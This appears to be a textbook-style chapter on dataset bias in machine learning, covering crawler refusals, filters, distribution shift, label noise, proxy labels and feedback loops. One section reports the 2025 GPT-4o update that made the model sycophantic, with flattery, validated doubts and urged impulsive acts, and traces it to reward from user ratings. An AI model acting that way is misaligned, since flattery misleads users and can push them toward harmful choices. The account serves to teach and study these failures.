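| Outlets with high factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Outlets with mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Outlets with low factual accuracy | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral outlets | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 19.6% |
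| Right-leaning outlets | 4.1% |

These differences could change the mix of text considerably. If neutral and right-leaning outlets had published equal amounts of text, and a developer collected only from those that permit GPTBot, the developer would get 42% of the neutral text and 95.9% of the right-leaning text. The neutral share would fall from one half to about 30%.

The gap is smaller on another measure of politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined some 15,000 websites of all kinds, classified by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. They found that 18.5% of sites with a balanced audience blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of sites with a strongly partisan audience on either side. In September 2022, before many sites began refusing crawlers, the rates for Common Crawl's crawler were similar, at 2.6% of balanced sites and 3.0% of partisan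 ones.

It is harder to show that refusals have already changed training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English text from Common Crawl, the share of text from outlets with high factual accuracy fell from 0.46% in the first release of 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. The share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. Elsewhere they report much larger growth in partisan text between the periods before and after 2023, 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size. They do not claim that blocking caused the change, and partisan sites may simply have published more.

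Compliance with robots.txt is also voluntary, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite studies from 2025 which found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Several newspapers block most AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's because they have licensing agreements with the company, so the gaps in training data may differ between developers. Many sites also restrict use in their terms of service. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research by Longpre and colleagues, which found that robots.txt restricted 5% of C4, another dataset from Common Crawl, but that the figure rose to 45% when they included terms of service.

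#### What filters remove

Developers then filter the pages they have, and a language filter alone can remove a large part of the web. About half of the million most visited websites are primarily in English, so an English-only dataset such as FineWeb leaves out most of the content on the other half. Japanese and Spanish each account for about 6% of sites.

Quality filters can remove still more. To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, researchers used a language model to score half a million passages for educational value, then trained a small model to imitate those scores and score the rest. They kept passages that scored at least 3 out of 5. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied the same scoring model to FineWeb releases, only 8.3% of the text from before 2022 and 9.7% of the later text passed. Models trained on the educational subset did better on several tests of knowledge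 and reasoning. But the filter discarded over 90% of the text based on one model's scores, and people who write informally may express the same knowledge in ways that score lower.

Filters for offensive content can have a similar side effect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a 2021 audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues, which found that filtering disproportionately excluded text from and about minorities. For example, a filter based on a list of forbidden words can remove a support forum along with the abuse it targets if both use the same words.

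The rise from 8.3% to 9.7% also bears on the common worry that average quality will fall as good educational sources refuse crawlers. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl from those same pages by August 2025, yet Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in average quality. But the score measures how educational a passage seems, not whether the text covers the same subjects as before or whether its claims are correct.

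### Time as a form of selection

The date of collection also limits which cases are included. A model trained on data up to 2024 may be in use in 2026, but its training set contains no cases from 2026. By then the mix of inputs may have changed (covariate shift), and so may the right answers (concept shift). For web text, the problem is worse when sites block crawlers. If a newspaper blocks a crawler, old copies of its articles remain in existing archives, so the training data includes its reporting only up to a certain date.

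Old pages outnumber new ones in a corpus that combines many years. Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of text from each of ten years, and a company had one chief executive for the first nine and another for the tenth. If each year's text names the current chief executive equally often, a model that learned only how often each name appears would give the former executive's name 90% of the time. Dates in the surrounding text can help the model separate the two answers, but many pages have no clear date, and people rarely state the date when they ask a question.

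Training on new text alone may also make a model forget what it learned earlier. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 successive snapshots of Common Crawl to test how well language models learn from new text without forgetting the old. They updated the models with text from each new period and measured the loss on held-out text from different periods. Mixing a fixed share of older text into each update, with a suitable schedule for the size of the training steps, gave about the same loss as retraining from scratch and needed 2.6 times less computation. Older text was essential to prevent forgetting on general web pages but less so in some specialised areas. The best mix therefore depends on how quickly a subject changes.

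In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the patient population and the model was raising false alarms (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Many patients now had a fever from the virus, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Adding more past records of feverish patients would not have solved this problem, because those records reflected the earlier relationship.

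### Correcting the mix with importance weights

If developers know how the training inputs differ from those in use, they can give some examples more influence. The standard method, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each example by

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x)

Weighting each training example by w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x) makes the average loss under the training distribution equal the ordinary average loss in use. An input that is twice as common in use as in training counts double. This requires the right answers for each input to be the same in both populations, an assumption called covariate shift.

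Developers can calculate the weights without labels from the target population. They can collect unlabelled inputs from deployment, mix them with an equal number of training inputs, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of coming from deployment, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the classifier's probabilities are wrong, the weights will be wrong too.

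Suppose that 90% of the patients in a training set are under 65, but only 50% of the patients the model will be used on are. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for younger patients and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for older ones. This restores the right mix but makes the average less precise, because it depends heavily on relatively few older patients. Statisticians estimate how much weighting increases the variance by dividing the average squared weight by the square of the average weight. The result is 2.8, so 10,000 weighted examples have about the precision of 3,600 unweighted ones. Bradley and colleagues report a larger increase for the Census Household Pulse, whose weights and sample design raised the variance of its estimates by a factor of 4.4 to 4.8. This reduces 75,000 responses to the precision of about 16,000.

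#### Cases that nobody collected

The weight is undefined for an input that occurs in use but never in training, since P_train(x) is zero. If the training set in the example had no patients over 65, no weight could supply the missing information. Inputs that are very rare in training cause a milder problem. If a group makes up 10% of cases in use but only 10 of 10,000 training examples, each of those examples gets a weight of 100, so one unusual patient or wrong label can have a large effect.

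The vaccine surveys show why collection matters. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither, and in one wave these 21 people made up about 1% of respondents. When Bradley and colleagues removed them, the estimated vaccination rate rose by 0.5 percentage points and moved further from the truth. A survey that recruits through Facebook doesn't reach such people, so it can't give their answers more weight. It can match the population's age and sex only by counting some Facebook users more than others.

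#### Selection on traits that nobody recorded

Weights can correct only for differences that appear in the inputs. In the earlier example, people who would say yes were 1.4 times as likely to respond as people who would say no. If the same is true within every age group, weighting by age doesn't remove the error, because each group's respondents still include too many people who would say yes. In Rubin's classification, these responses are missing not at random.

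Something like this probably happened in the Household Pulse survey. Its operators weighted responses by education, race, age and sex, yet it still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political partisanship and rural residence may have contributed, since both correlate with vaccination. The survey did not record partisanship, and its weights did not account for rural residence.

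Bradley and colleagues also tested how much the choice of weights mattered by reweighting a March 2021 wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did. The error rose by one point, to an overestimate of 2 points, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time. Most of the difference between the surveys therefore came from how they recruited people, which weighting by age and gender could not correct.

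Another survey, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, later weighted its responses so that the vaccination rate matched the CDC's figure. This necessarily removes the error in that rate, but it requires knowing the true rate in advance and doesn't guarantee accurate results for the survey's other questions.

Web text has the same problem. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers adjust how they sample text based on which outlets refuse to have theirs collected. If 58% of neutral news outlets refuse, a developer could weight the text of the other 42% by 1/0.42, or about 2.4. This would restore the share of neutral news, but it would represent the missing outlets only if the remaining ones are similar to them. Outlets that do the most original reporting may have the strongest reason to refuse, and the developer would then be giving extra weight to outlets that do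 less of it.

#### Networks that fit every example

Weighting the training examples can also fail when both the weights and the data are good. A large neural network may have enough capacity to fit every training example almost perfectly. If its loss on each example is zero, the weighted total is zero too, whatever positive weights the developer chose. Two networks that both reach zero loss but behave differently on new cases therefore have the same total, so the weights don't help choose between them.

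Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found in experiments that importance weights influenced their networks early in training, but that the influence faded as training continued. Penalising large parameter values restored some of the effect, but developers then had to find the right size of penalty by trial.

Weights matter more when a model cannot fit all its examples, because it must then accept errors on some of them, and the weights affect which ones. Developers of large language models typically show the model most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so it does not fit every passage, and changing the share of each source changes what it learns. Weights also affected the reward model of Driss and colleagues, who chose them by their effect on labelled examples. This avoids estimating P_use(x)/P_train(x) but requires correct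 answers for examples from the population where the model will work.

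## What happens when the recorded answer is not the true one?

A training set can contain the right mix of cases and still record wrong answers for some of them. A radiologist misses a tumour, an annotator clicks the wrong button, or a company records something easy to measure instead of what it wants to predict. Giving some kinds of case more weight doesn't correct this, because the error is in P(y | x), the probability of each answer for a given input. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and which ones.

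### Three patterns of error

Researchers call wrong labels "label noise" and classify it by what determines the chance of an error. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, set out the usual definitions:

- Uniform error: every label has the same chance of being wrong, and every wrong answer is equally likely. Random typing mistakes come close to this.
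- Class-dependent error: the chance depends on the true answer but not on the individual case. According to *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), this is common when online workers sort images into classes that look alike.
- Case-dependent error: the chance also depends on the individual input. Medical images are the standard example, because some are much harder to read than others.

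Annotators differ from one another too. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) therefore gives each annotator a separate pattern of case-dependent error.

Islam and colleagues produced case-dependent errors by damaging images and having a pool of classifiers label them. Speckle thickens the strokes of a handwritten 4 until the gap at the top closes and it looks like a 9. A dog in a low-contrast image becomes a dark silhouette that could be a cat. These errors affect particular images and lean towards particular wrong answers, so they don't cancel out as random mistakes tend to.

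### Why uniform errors often leave a decision unchanged

Suppose the true answer for some input is positive with probability p, and every label has a chance e of being flipped. A positive label then has two possible origins. Either the case was positive and its label survived, which has probability (1 − e)p, or the case was negative and its label flipped, which has probability e(1 − p). Together they give:

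recorded probability = e + (1 − 2e)p

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) uses the same formula. When p is 0.5, the recorded probability is also 0.5 for any e. If e is below 0.5, the recorded probability rises with p, so it stays on the same side of 0.5 as p. With e = 0.2, for example, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74. A model that learned the recorded probabilities perfectly would be less confident than it should be but would make the same yes-or-no decisions.

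The result extends to more than two classes. If uniform errors affect a share e of the labels and there are K classes, the most probable answer stays the most probable as long as e is below (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, just under 90% of the labels can be wrong, because the errors are spread evenly over the nine other answers.

Thresholds other than 50% do move. A hospital might order a scan whenever the chance of disease exceeds 25%, since missing a case is worse than doing an unnecessary scan. If 30% of labels flip, a patient whose true chance of disease is p has a recorded chance of 0.3 + 0.4p. This is never below 30%, so the hospital would scan everyone. *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (2019) gives a counter-example, with a flip rate of 30% and a cost setting of 0.25, in which uniform errors change the best decision rule because the two mistakes are not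 equally bad. A hospital that knew the flip rate could raise the threshold to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 40% and make the right decisions again.

All this assumes enough data to estimate the recorded probabilities. Flipping a fraction e of labels multiplies the distance between a probability and the threshold by 1 − 2e, so telling which side a borderline case is on takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels flip and 25 times as many when 40% do. The model must also learn the average label for similar cases instead of memorising each label. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) notes that deep neural networks can fit even wrong labels and then perform poorly on new cases.

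### One-sided errors

Many errors go mostly in one direction. Clinics miss diseases more often than they invent them, and police records omit crimes that nobody reported. If a is the share of true positives recorded as negative and b is the share of true negatives recorded as positive, the formula becomes:

recorded probability = b + (1 − a − b)p

Suppose clinics fail to record 40% of one group's positive cases and never record a false positive, so that a = 0.4 and b = 0. A true probability of 0.7 becomes 0.42 in the records, and the decision changes from yes to no.

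| True probability | Recorded, with 20% of all labels flipped | Recorded, with 40% of positives missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Everyone in the group with a true probability between 50% and 83% gets the wrong decision, and collecting more records from the same clinics makes the model more confident in that decision. If the clinics missed 40% of positives in every group, the patients' ranking would stay the same, and lowering the threshold to 30% would correct the decisions. If the clinics miss 40% of positives in only one group, the ranking changes. A patient from that group with a true probability of 80% has a recorded probability of 48% and ranks below a patient from another group whose true probability is 50%.

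Case-dependent errors are not always this harmful. If both kinds of mistake are equally likely for a given input, and that likelihood is below 50%, the 50% threshold still holds for that input. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) models annotators who err most on borderline cases, where even a perfect model would often be wrong. Even when the threshold holds, inputs can be ranked in the wrong order. An input with p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 40% has a recorded probability of 0.58, lower than the 0.66 of an input with p = 0.7 and a flip rate of 10%.

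In the worst case, more data cannot remove the damage that wrong recorded answers do to a model. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that when these mistakes may depend on both the case and its true answer, no method can guarantee that the model's error rate will fall below a floor proportional to the amount of noise.

Myrtakis and colleagues cite estimates that 8% to 20% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. They also cite a 2022 study in which class-dependent errors in 20% of the labels lowered test accuracy by up to about 20%, whereas robust models can tolerate uniform errors. These are upper figures from other people's experiments, so the loss may be smaller on a typical dataset.

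### When health-care cost stands in for health need

A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of the one the model is meant to predict. Every label can be recorded accurately and still not measure what the developers want to know. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial model that US health systems used to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to know who was sickest, but the developers had trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

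The researchers had unusual access to the model's inputs, scores and training objective, according to their full article, reproduced in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used a year of insurance claims, excluding the patient's race, to predict total medical spending in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for consideration.

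The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements matter because a count of diagnosed conditions is itself a proxy for health. If Black patients have less access to doctors, some of their illnesses may go undiagnosed, and the true gap could be wider.

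Comparing the predictions with the recorded label would not have revealed the problem. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the model predicted cost about equally well for both. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including barriers to care that come with poverty, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that both the model and the use of cost as a reliable measure would have passed a conventional validity check.

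To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until those two groups were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, a widely quoted result that comes from this simulation rather than from a new model.

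They also trained three new models in the same way on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table shows the top 3% of patients by each model's risk score.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs among the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions among the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
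| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on illness selected almost twice the share of Black patients as the one trained on total cost. It was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so choosing the label also meant choosing the programme's purpose. Cost was a defensible label if the aim was to save money, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mainly work by preventing crises and don't reduce spending overall.

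Doctors made many of the final decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, random selection would have made that share 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the label with a combination of predicted health and predicted cost. With the same inputs and training method, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

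### When approval stands in for quality

Developers of chatbots often use people's ratings as labels. A rating records whether someone liked a reply, while the developer usually wants to know whether the reply was accurate and useful. Suppose 70% of users would, on reflection, prefer the more accurate of two replies. If a random fifth of all users click the reply they didn't mean to choose, 62% of the ratings still favour the more accurate one. But if 40% of the users who would prefer the more accurate reply on reflection instead pick the other because it agrees with them, only 42% of the ratings favour the more accurate one. A reward model trained on these ratings will give the agreeable reply a higher score.

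Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, the company updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

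The update had added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Which reply scores highest can depend on how the signals are weighted. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and user approval scores the flattering one two points higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points higher overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points lower. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes the same mechanism. It says the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

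Before release, the company tried the update on a small number of users and measured the results partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of label it had used in training. The users seemed to like the model, and the other standard evaluations looked good, but none of these measures tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

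This explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company describes it as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and neither this account nor *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter post about the incident, reports a test that removed only the user ratings. The ratings probably contributed but may not have been the only cause. In the shorter post, OpenAI blames a focus on "short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That measure could still miss harmful advice that users remain happy with.

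### Which repair suits which error

#### Asking more people

Several annotators can label each case and take a majority vote. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. This works for slips of attention but not for errors that annotators share. If a damaged 4 looks so much like a 9 that each annotator has a 60% chance of mislabeling it, a majority of three will be wrong 65% of the time. Annotators with the same prejudice will likewise confirm one another's mistakes.

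Even when errors are independent, repeated labelling is not always the best use of a budget. By the earlier formula, a borderline example with three votes is worth about 1.7 examples with one label each, though it uses three labels. If new cases are easy to find, a developer learns more by labelling three different ones. Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, where wrong labels distort the measurement itself.

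#### Correcting the loss

If developers know how often each class is mislabelled, they can adjust the loss function. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives the formula for two classes. Let L(y) be the loss of the model's output if the true label is y, let −y be the opposite label, and let σ_y be the chance that a true label y was flipped. The corrected loss for a recorded label y is:

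[(1 − σ₋y) × L(y) − σ_y × L(−y)] / (1 − σ_y − σ₋y)

On average over the flips, the corrected loss equals the loss under the true labels. For example, suppose a clinic that misses 40% of illnesses sees 100 similar patients, 70 of whom are ill. Its records show 42 positives and 58 negatives. If the loss simply counts mistakes, predicting "ill" for everyone appears to make 58 mistakes and predicting "healthy" only 42. Under the corrected loss, each recorded positive adds −0.4/0.6 to the total for "ill" and 1/0.6 to the total for "healthy", while recorded negatives count as before. The totals are 58 − 28 = 30 for "ill" and 70 for "healthy", which are the true numbers of mistakes.

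The correction suits class-dependent errors, but it needs the error rates. Developers can estimate these by having experts check a random sample of cases, including ones recorded as negative. A single pair of rates will still be wrong if clinics miss a larger share of illnesses in one group than in another.

Some losses can be used without knowing how often labels are wrong. A loss is symmetric if its values under the two possible labels always add up to the same constant C. When a share e of labels flips uniformly, the expected loss becomes (1 − e)L + e(C − L), or (1 − 2e)L + eC. If e is below one half, the model that minimises this also minimises L, so developers don't need the exact value of e. Absolute error is symmetric when the model outputs a probability. The commonly used logarithmic loss isn't, and it grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in an answer that contradicts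 the label, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) extends the method to positive and negative sets that are contaminated at different rates. Developers don't need to know those rates if they want a good ranking or a low average of the two classes' error rates.

#### Distrusting examples that fit badly

Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular training methods, treat examples with an unusually high loss as probably mislabelled. Islam and colleagues tested both on data where the errors came from damaged inputs, and found failures that did not appear at similar error rates when the errors came from unreliable raters. This is probably because a damaged 4 labelled as a 9 looks like a 9, so the wrong label fits well and its loss is low.

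Theory also gives some reason to expect only modest gains from methods that account for wrong labels. *Label Noise* (2024) shows that training as if every label were correct is nearly optimal in the worst case, even when errors depend on the individual example. The errors can still do harm, but no method can do much better against every possible pattern of error. Methods that do better on a particular dataset rely on extra knowledge, such as the error rates or a set of trusted labels.

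#### Changing what the labels record

None of these methods would have repaired the health-care model, because its cost records were accurate. Developers need another measure, closer to what they want to predict, for at least some of the cases. A fairly small sample can be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the health-care example and reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

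Trusted labels can also help with ratings. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings from Arena mixed with ratings that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The flagged ratings could make the model worse, especially when they were numerous relative to the human ones. Using a curated set of expert preferences to learn how much each record should count restored the model's performance in almost all cases.

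In another experiment, Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, supplied the preferences. A reward model trained on 110,000 of its labels did worse on held-out test examples than one trained on 45,000 human ratings, and adding the machine labels to the human ratings did not improve on the human ratings alone. Combining the two with learned weights did better than either source. The method learns these weights from a small, curated set of trusted examples, so if those examples had also rewarded flattery, the weights would have favoured ratings that rewarded it.

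## What happens when a model's decisions shape its next training data?

A bank that uses a model to choose borrowers later learns whether those borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it rejected would have. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only if an earlier decision allowed them. If the bank retrains its model on the repayment records, the old model's decisions determine which examples the new one learns from, a form of feedback that Pagan and colleagues call an ML model loop. A model can also create feedback by changing the outcomes themselves or by supplying some of its successor's labels.

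### Outcomes that exist only for accepted cases

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on selective labels in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and financial auditing. Judges, for example, find out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release the defendant. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients, which can distort estimates of other tests' accuracy.

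Records of accepted cases may not show which of two models is better. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is recorded for only 25% of a population, half of those outcomes are positive, and all the cases look alike. One model always predicts a negative outcome and another always predicts a positive one, so each is wrong on half of the recorded cases. If every hidden outcome is negative, the first model's error rate across the population is 12.5% and the second's is 87.5%. If every hidden outcome is positive, the error rates are reversed. Mansouri uses the average of the largest losses instead of the error rate, but the conclusion is the same. More records from the same decisions would leave the same 75% of outcomes unknown.

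Mansouri narrows the range by assuming a limit on how much the odds of a positive outcome can differ between hidden and recorded cases that look alike. If the odds differ by at most a factor of two, between one third and two thirds of the hidden outcomes are positive, and both models have error rates between 37.5% and 62.5%. The historical records cannot confirm that limit, so someone has to justify it from other knowledge.

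*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites lending research that found that testing a model on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for skewed samples often fail here, even if the records include every trait that influenced the decision. For instance, reweighting the sample cannot make up for a kind of applicant that the bank always rejects.

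### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose one crime occurs every day in each of two districts, A and B. Past records show 51 crimes in A and 50 in B. The police have one patrol, which goes each day to the district with more recorded crimes and logs the crime it finds there. The patrol therefore goes to A every day, and after 100 days the records show 151 crimes in A and 50 in B. A now accounts for 75% of recorded crime, although both districts have the same amount of crime and every record is accurate.

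This patrol rule is extreme because a lead of one record completely determines where the police go. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed a milder rule in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and patrol the matching district. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour. A district with 60% of the records therefore has a 60% chance of a visit.

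If both districts have the same crime rate, A's share of the records settles at a random value. That value follows a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. With 51 and 50, the share ends up between about 41% and 60% in 95% of cases. If past policing left 80 records in A and 20 in B, the loop on average keeps A's share at 80%, neither enlarging nor correcting the old imbalance, and the police never learn that the districts have the same crime rate.

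With unequal rates, the result is more drastic. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the records will approach 100%. If the records are equal at first, the next one comes from B with probability 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%. That tends to raise B's share, which brings B more patrols and still more records. At every later split, B's expected share of new records is also higher than its current share, so its share keeps tending to rise. Ensign and colleagues think patrols should match each district's share of crime, which would give B only 52.4% of them.

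The theorem describes the limit after infinitely many visits, and a small difference in crime takes a very long time to produce this result. If each district starts with 50 records and we ignore chance, B would reach two thirds of the records only after the police had logged about 150,000 crimes. Larger differences speed this up. Discarding old records also speeds it up, because each new record then counts for more.

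Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, that began with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Estimates of drug use implied that the first area should receive 56.7% of patrols. Each old record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. By the end of 1,000 simulated days, the police were sending every patrol to the first area.

Police also receive reports from residents, which do not depend on where officers go. When discovered and reported crimes count equally, the urn formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. The reports therefore remove most, but not all, of the runaway effect. This assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they do not.

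They correct for this by discarding more of the records from places that police visit often. If the patrol goes to A on 90% of days and B on the rest, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The chance of adding a record from A is then 0.9 × 0.1 times A's crime rate, and the chance of adding one from B is 0.1 × 0.9 times B's. Both factors are 0.09, so new records accumulate in proportion to crime. The drawback is that the police use only 18% of their discoveries if the crime rates are equal. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to the chance of a visit has a similar effect.

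The correction cannot work if the police never visit one district. In the example with 51 and 50 records, the patrol always goes to A, so the police would discard every new record and learn nothing new about B. In simulations of the PredPol software, the correction brought predictions close to the right ratio, although they remained noisy.

### Evidence from real patrols

The simulations rely on assumptions about how police behave. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested an algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Every day, officers received a map of twenty target areas, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map came from either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which.

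*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the areas the algorithm chose also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

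This is evidence against the claim that the algorithm immediately made arrests more skewed than an analyst's maps did. It does not test the runaway loop in the urn model, because the algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from the public, while the loop depends on crimes that officers discover themselves. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that leave officers more discretion.

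The design also makes slow effects hard to detect. A feedback loop builds up over months, but the trial switched between the two kinds of map from day to day in the same divisions, so any lasting change in the crime records would affect both kinds. The trial also could not show whether arrests were already biased, or whether stops and searches changed. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, notes that the original trial's authors had ties to PredPol, and two of them, Brantingham and Mohler, also wrote the study of arrests.

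Jabri studied a US jurisdiction of over a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the software began to include burglaries of homes and businesses in its predictions, which changed the areas it recommended. It kept calculating the old recommendations in the background, so Jabri could compare areas that police were told to patrol with similar areas that they would have been told to patrol without the change. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. Evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose was weaker, and the effects on arrests differed by race, to the disadvantage of Black people.

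The direction of a loop can therefore depend on which crimes are in the model's training data. If patrols deter robberies, recorded robberies fall where the police go, and a model retrained on those records will send fewer patrols there. If patrols find traffic offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, a model retrained on those records will send more. Jabri measured how patrols affected the records, but not how later predictions changed.

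The Markup (2021) analysed some of the more than seven million PredPol predictions from 2018 to 2021 that the news site Gizmodo had found exposed online. It found that the predictions disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could an old skew in crime reports that never grew.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A model can also change the outcome it predicts, as in the earlier case of a lender that charges more interest to applicants it expects to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In the usual theory of training, developers vary the model's parameters θ while the population stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues let each model produce its own distribution of cases, D(θ). They define two kinds of model that developers might aim for:

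- A stable model has the lowest possible loss on the distribution it produces. Retraining it on new data from D(θ) returns the same model.
- An optimal model has the lowest loss of all when each model faces the distribution it would itself produce.

"Performative Prediction" uses a biased coin to show that a stable model can differ from an optimal one, and the same mathematics applies to loans. Suppose that without any predictions, 60% of one group and 40% of another would default. The bank sets interest rates by its predictions, and for each percentage point a group's prediction is above or below 50%, the group's real default rate moves 0.3 points in the same direction. The bank starts by predicting 60% and 40%. When it acts on these predictions, the default rates become 63% and 37%. It retrains on those outcomes, and its new predictions move the rates to 63.9% and 36.1%. With further retraining,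 the predictions settle at 64.3% and 35.7%, where the model is stable because its predictions match the outcomes they help cause.

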